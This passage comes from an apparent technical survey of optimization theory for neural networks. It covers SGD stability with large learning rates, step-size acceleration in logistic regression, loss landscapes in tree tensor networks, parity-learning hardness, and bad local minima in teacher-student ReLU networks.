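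Emmanouilidis, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved in *SGD with Large Learning Rates* that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SGD eventually enters the stable region and never leaves. Their proof starts from the point where the loss has fallen to δ/3 times the stability threshold. Inside the region the loss falls on average, and a non-negative quantity that never rises on average has a probability of at most δ/3 of ever reaching 3/δ times its starting value, which here is the threshold. From then on the loss is of order 1/(γ²δηT), which matches the one-weight calculation. If η is proportional to the planned number of steps T, the rate becomes 1/T². SGD then matches the rate of Nesterov's accelerated method without using momentum, but this rate is still sublinear.

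The constants delay this gain. For 1,000 examples, a batch size of 1, a margin of 0.1 and η = 1, the stability threshold is a loss of about 3·10⁻⁷. With δ = 0.1, the theorem's bound on the time to reach the region is tens of billions of steps, ignoring hidden constants and logarithms. Larger steps can help much sooner in practice. In an experiment in the June paper, the training loss of an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 fell faster with larger SGD steps.

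Both papers also cover networks with one hidden layer, but the slope of the activation must stay between some α and 1, with α above 1/(1 + γ), which excludes ReLU. For a margin γ of 0.1, the slope can vary only between 0.91 and 1, so the activation is almost linear.

The gains are larger for full gradient descent. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* shows that large step sizes reduce the number of steps from log(1/ε)/λ to log(1/ε)/√λ when λ is small compared with 1/n. With λ = 10⁻⁴, reducing the error by a factor of e takes 100 steps instead of 10,000, up to constants. *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that, without weight decay, large adaptive step sizes reach an arbitrarily small loss within 1/γ² steps. Adaptive step sizes that reduce the loss at every step cannot achieve this, so temporary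 increases in the loss are part of what makes training fast on this problem.

### Landscapes with no bad minima

Some accounts of why networks train well rely on every local minimum of the loss being global, which is a weaker property than PL. This property does not give a convergence rate, because it does not limit how small the gradient can be away from the minima. The function w⁴ has only one minimum, but gradient descent approaches it sublinearly. Saddle points can be much worse, because the gradient vanishes there while the loss is still high.

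Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. They study tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree combines its children's outputs through a trainable map that is linear in each output. These models can compute any logical formula that uses each input once. Suppose the model can represent the target exactly and the loss is the squared error over all possible inputs. They prove that a local minimum is global if its weights have the smallest norm among all weights that compute the same function. Gradient flow preserves this condition if it holds at the start. Even without the condition, any point with nonzero loss has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. They checked the main theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

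No gradient descent method can learn all parities of k input bits in polynomially many steps. A parity indicates whether the number of ones in some unknown subset of the bits is odd. There are 2^k parities, and they are uncorrelated over random inputs, so any fixed function used to compute the gradient can correlate noticeably with only a few of them. For k = 32, its typical correlation with a parity is at most about 1.5·10⁻⁵, so the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is the target. The same argument applies to ReLU networks whose width is proportional to k.

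For the parity of all k bits, Furman and colleagues find that training can stall near the point where every entry of every node's map is ½. This is a critical point but not a minimum. Within a distance r of it, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(k/2+1). With k = 32 the exponent is 17, so any downhill path is almost flat near the point. If the loss fell exactly like −r¹⁷, gradient flow starting at r = 0.1 would need about 4·10¹² units of time to escape.

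This is consistent with the theorem for wide networks, in which the number of steps is polynomial in the number of training examples. A wide network can quickly memorise the parities of a thousand training inputs. To drive the loss to zero over all inputs, it must fit 2^k examples, about 4.3 billion for k = 32, and a number of steps polynomial in 2^k is exponential in k.

Ordinary ReLU networks can also have bad local minima. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network of the same type from random Gaussian inputs. The teacher's weights fit every input exactly, so the component losses share a minimiser. Yet when both networks had 17 neurons, only 13% of 10,000 gradient flow runs reached zero loss.

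The other runs ended at a few distinct loss levels, which depend on how many neurons point away from the teacher's neurons. The remaining neurons adjust to offset the resulting error until the gradient is zero, but the loss is still positive, so the PL condition fails at these points. In the limit of many input dimensions and small steps, SGD follows the same paths as gradient flow, so it can still get stuck at these points even though the examples share a minimiser.

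Extra neurons change the odds:

| Neurons in the trained network | Runs that reach zero loss | Runs that end with one neuron pointing away | Runs that end with two to four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13.1% | 27.5% | 55.5% |
| 18 | 59.3% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 19 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.4% |

Adding one neuron eliminates the minima in which a single neuron points away, but some minima with two or more such neurons survive. In another comparison in the same paper, gradient descent succeeded in only 77.5% of runs with 19 neurons, and in 99.5% when the output weights were also trained, so the exact benefit of the second extra neuron is uncertain. Huang and colleagues find that such networks can escape most bad minima with one or two spare neurons, while the theorems that guarantee a linear rate for arbitrary labels require very large widths. But their percentages measure how often runs succeed, not how fast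 they converge.
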